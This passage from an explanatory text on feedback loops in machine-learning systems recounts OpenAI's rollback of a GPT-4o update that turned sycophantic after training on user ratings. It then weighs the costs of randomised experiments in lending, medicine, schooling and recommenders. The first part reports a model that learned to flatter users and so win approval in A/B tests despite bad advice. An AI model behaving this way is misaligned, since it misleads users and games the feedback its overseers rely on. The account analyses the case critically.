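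The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. User ratings had also helped to train the updated model, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well in the test, however bad its advice. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Even a perfectly randomised test cannot reveal harm that appears after the test ends or that its measures don't capture.

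The episode is often cited as an example of feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, use it to illustrate that ratings can shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI's account supports some links of a possible loop better than others:

| Link | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| From ratings to training | Documented: the update used ratings as an additional reward signal |
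| From the new training to sycophantic answers | Likely, but the ratings were one of several changes that may have contributed |
| From the new answers to users' reactions | The A/B tests seemed favourable, but the account gives no figures |
| From those reactions to a later model | Not documented |

The second link is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. To separate the effects of the three named changes, the company could train eight versions, one for each way of including or omitting them, and measure sycophancy in each.

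The fourth link would have closed the loop if OpenAI had kept the update and trained the next model on users' ratings of its flattering answers. The next model might then have become even more sycophantic. Instead, staff noticed the problem and restored the old version within days. This was also feedback, since the model's behaviour led to a change of model, but it was balancing feedback and passed through people's judgement instead of the reward signal.

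### The price of an experiment

The harm to users depends on how far an experiment moves outputs from what the system would normally produce. If a classifier gives a result a 50% chance of being news, noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale that Wager and colleagues use changes this to 47.5% or 52.5%, which few users would notice. OPAB and the checkerboard test instead use random predictions that ignore the evidence about each case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 10% to 12%, an experiment would need to give about 7,600 people random predictions. This may be acceptable when choosing where a shirt appears on a web page, but lenders would have to approve loans that people could not repay.

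In medicine, a random prediction of death could lead doctors to withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a kind of trial in which only some caregivers see the model's predictions. This avoids giving doctors random predictions, but it doesn't show how patients with the same risk would fare under different predictions. To learn that, a hospital could randomise labels only for patients close to a cutoff, where either label is defensible, although the result would apply only to similar patients.

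Randomised experiments, where acceptable, can need far fewer people than natural experiments. The Wisconsin study of dropout warnings would have needed about 7,500 students near its cutoff to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect. If the state had assigned the label at random, about 1,100 students in each group would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 75% to 80%. But some students who needed help would have gone without the label, and the state would still have waited years to learn who graduated.

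Slow loops are the hardest to test. An experiment has to last at least one full cycle of the loop, so a two-week A/B test cannot measure the effect of a monthly retraining. Even Netflix's five-week experiment measured how viewers responded but not how their responses changed later recommendations.

Experiments on retraining also need several independently trained models in each group, because chance differences between two models can look like an effect. With ten models per group, each would learn from only 5% of the users. A recommender trained on so little data may respond to its users differently from the full system, so engineers could measure a stronger or weaker loop than the full system has.
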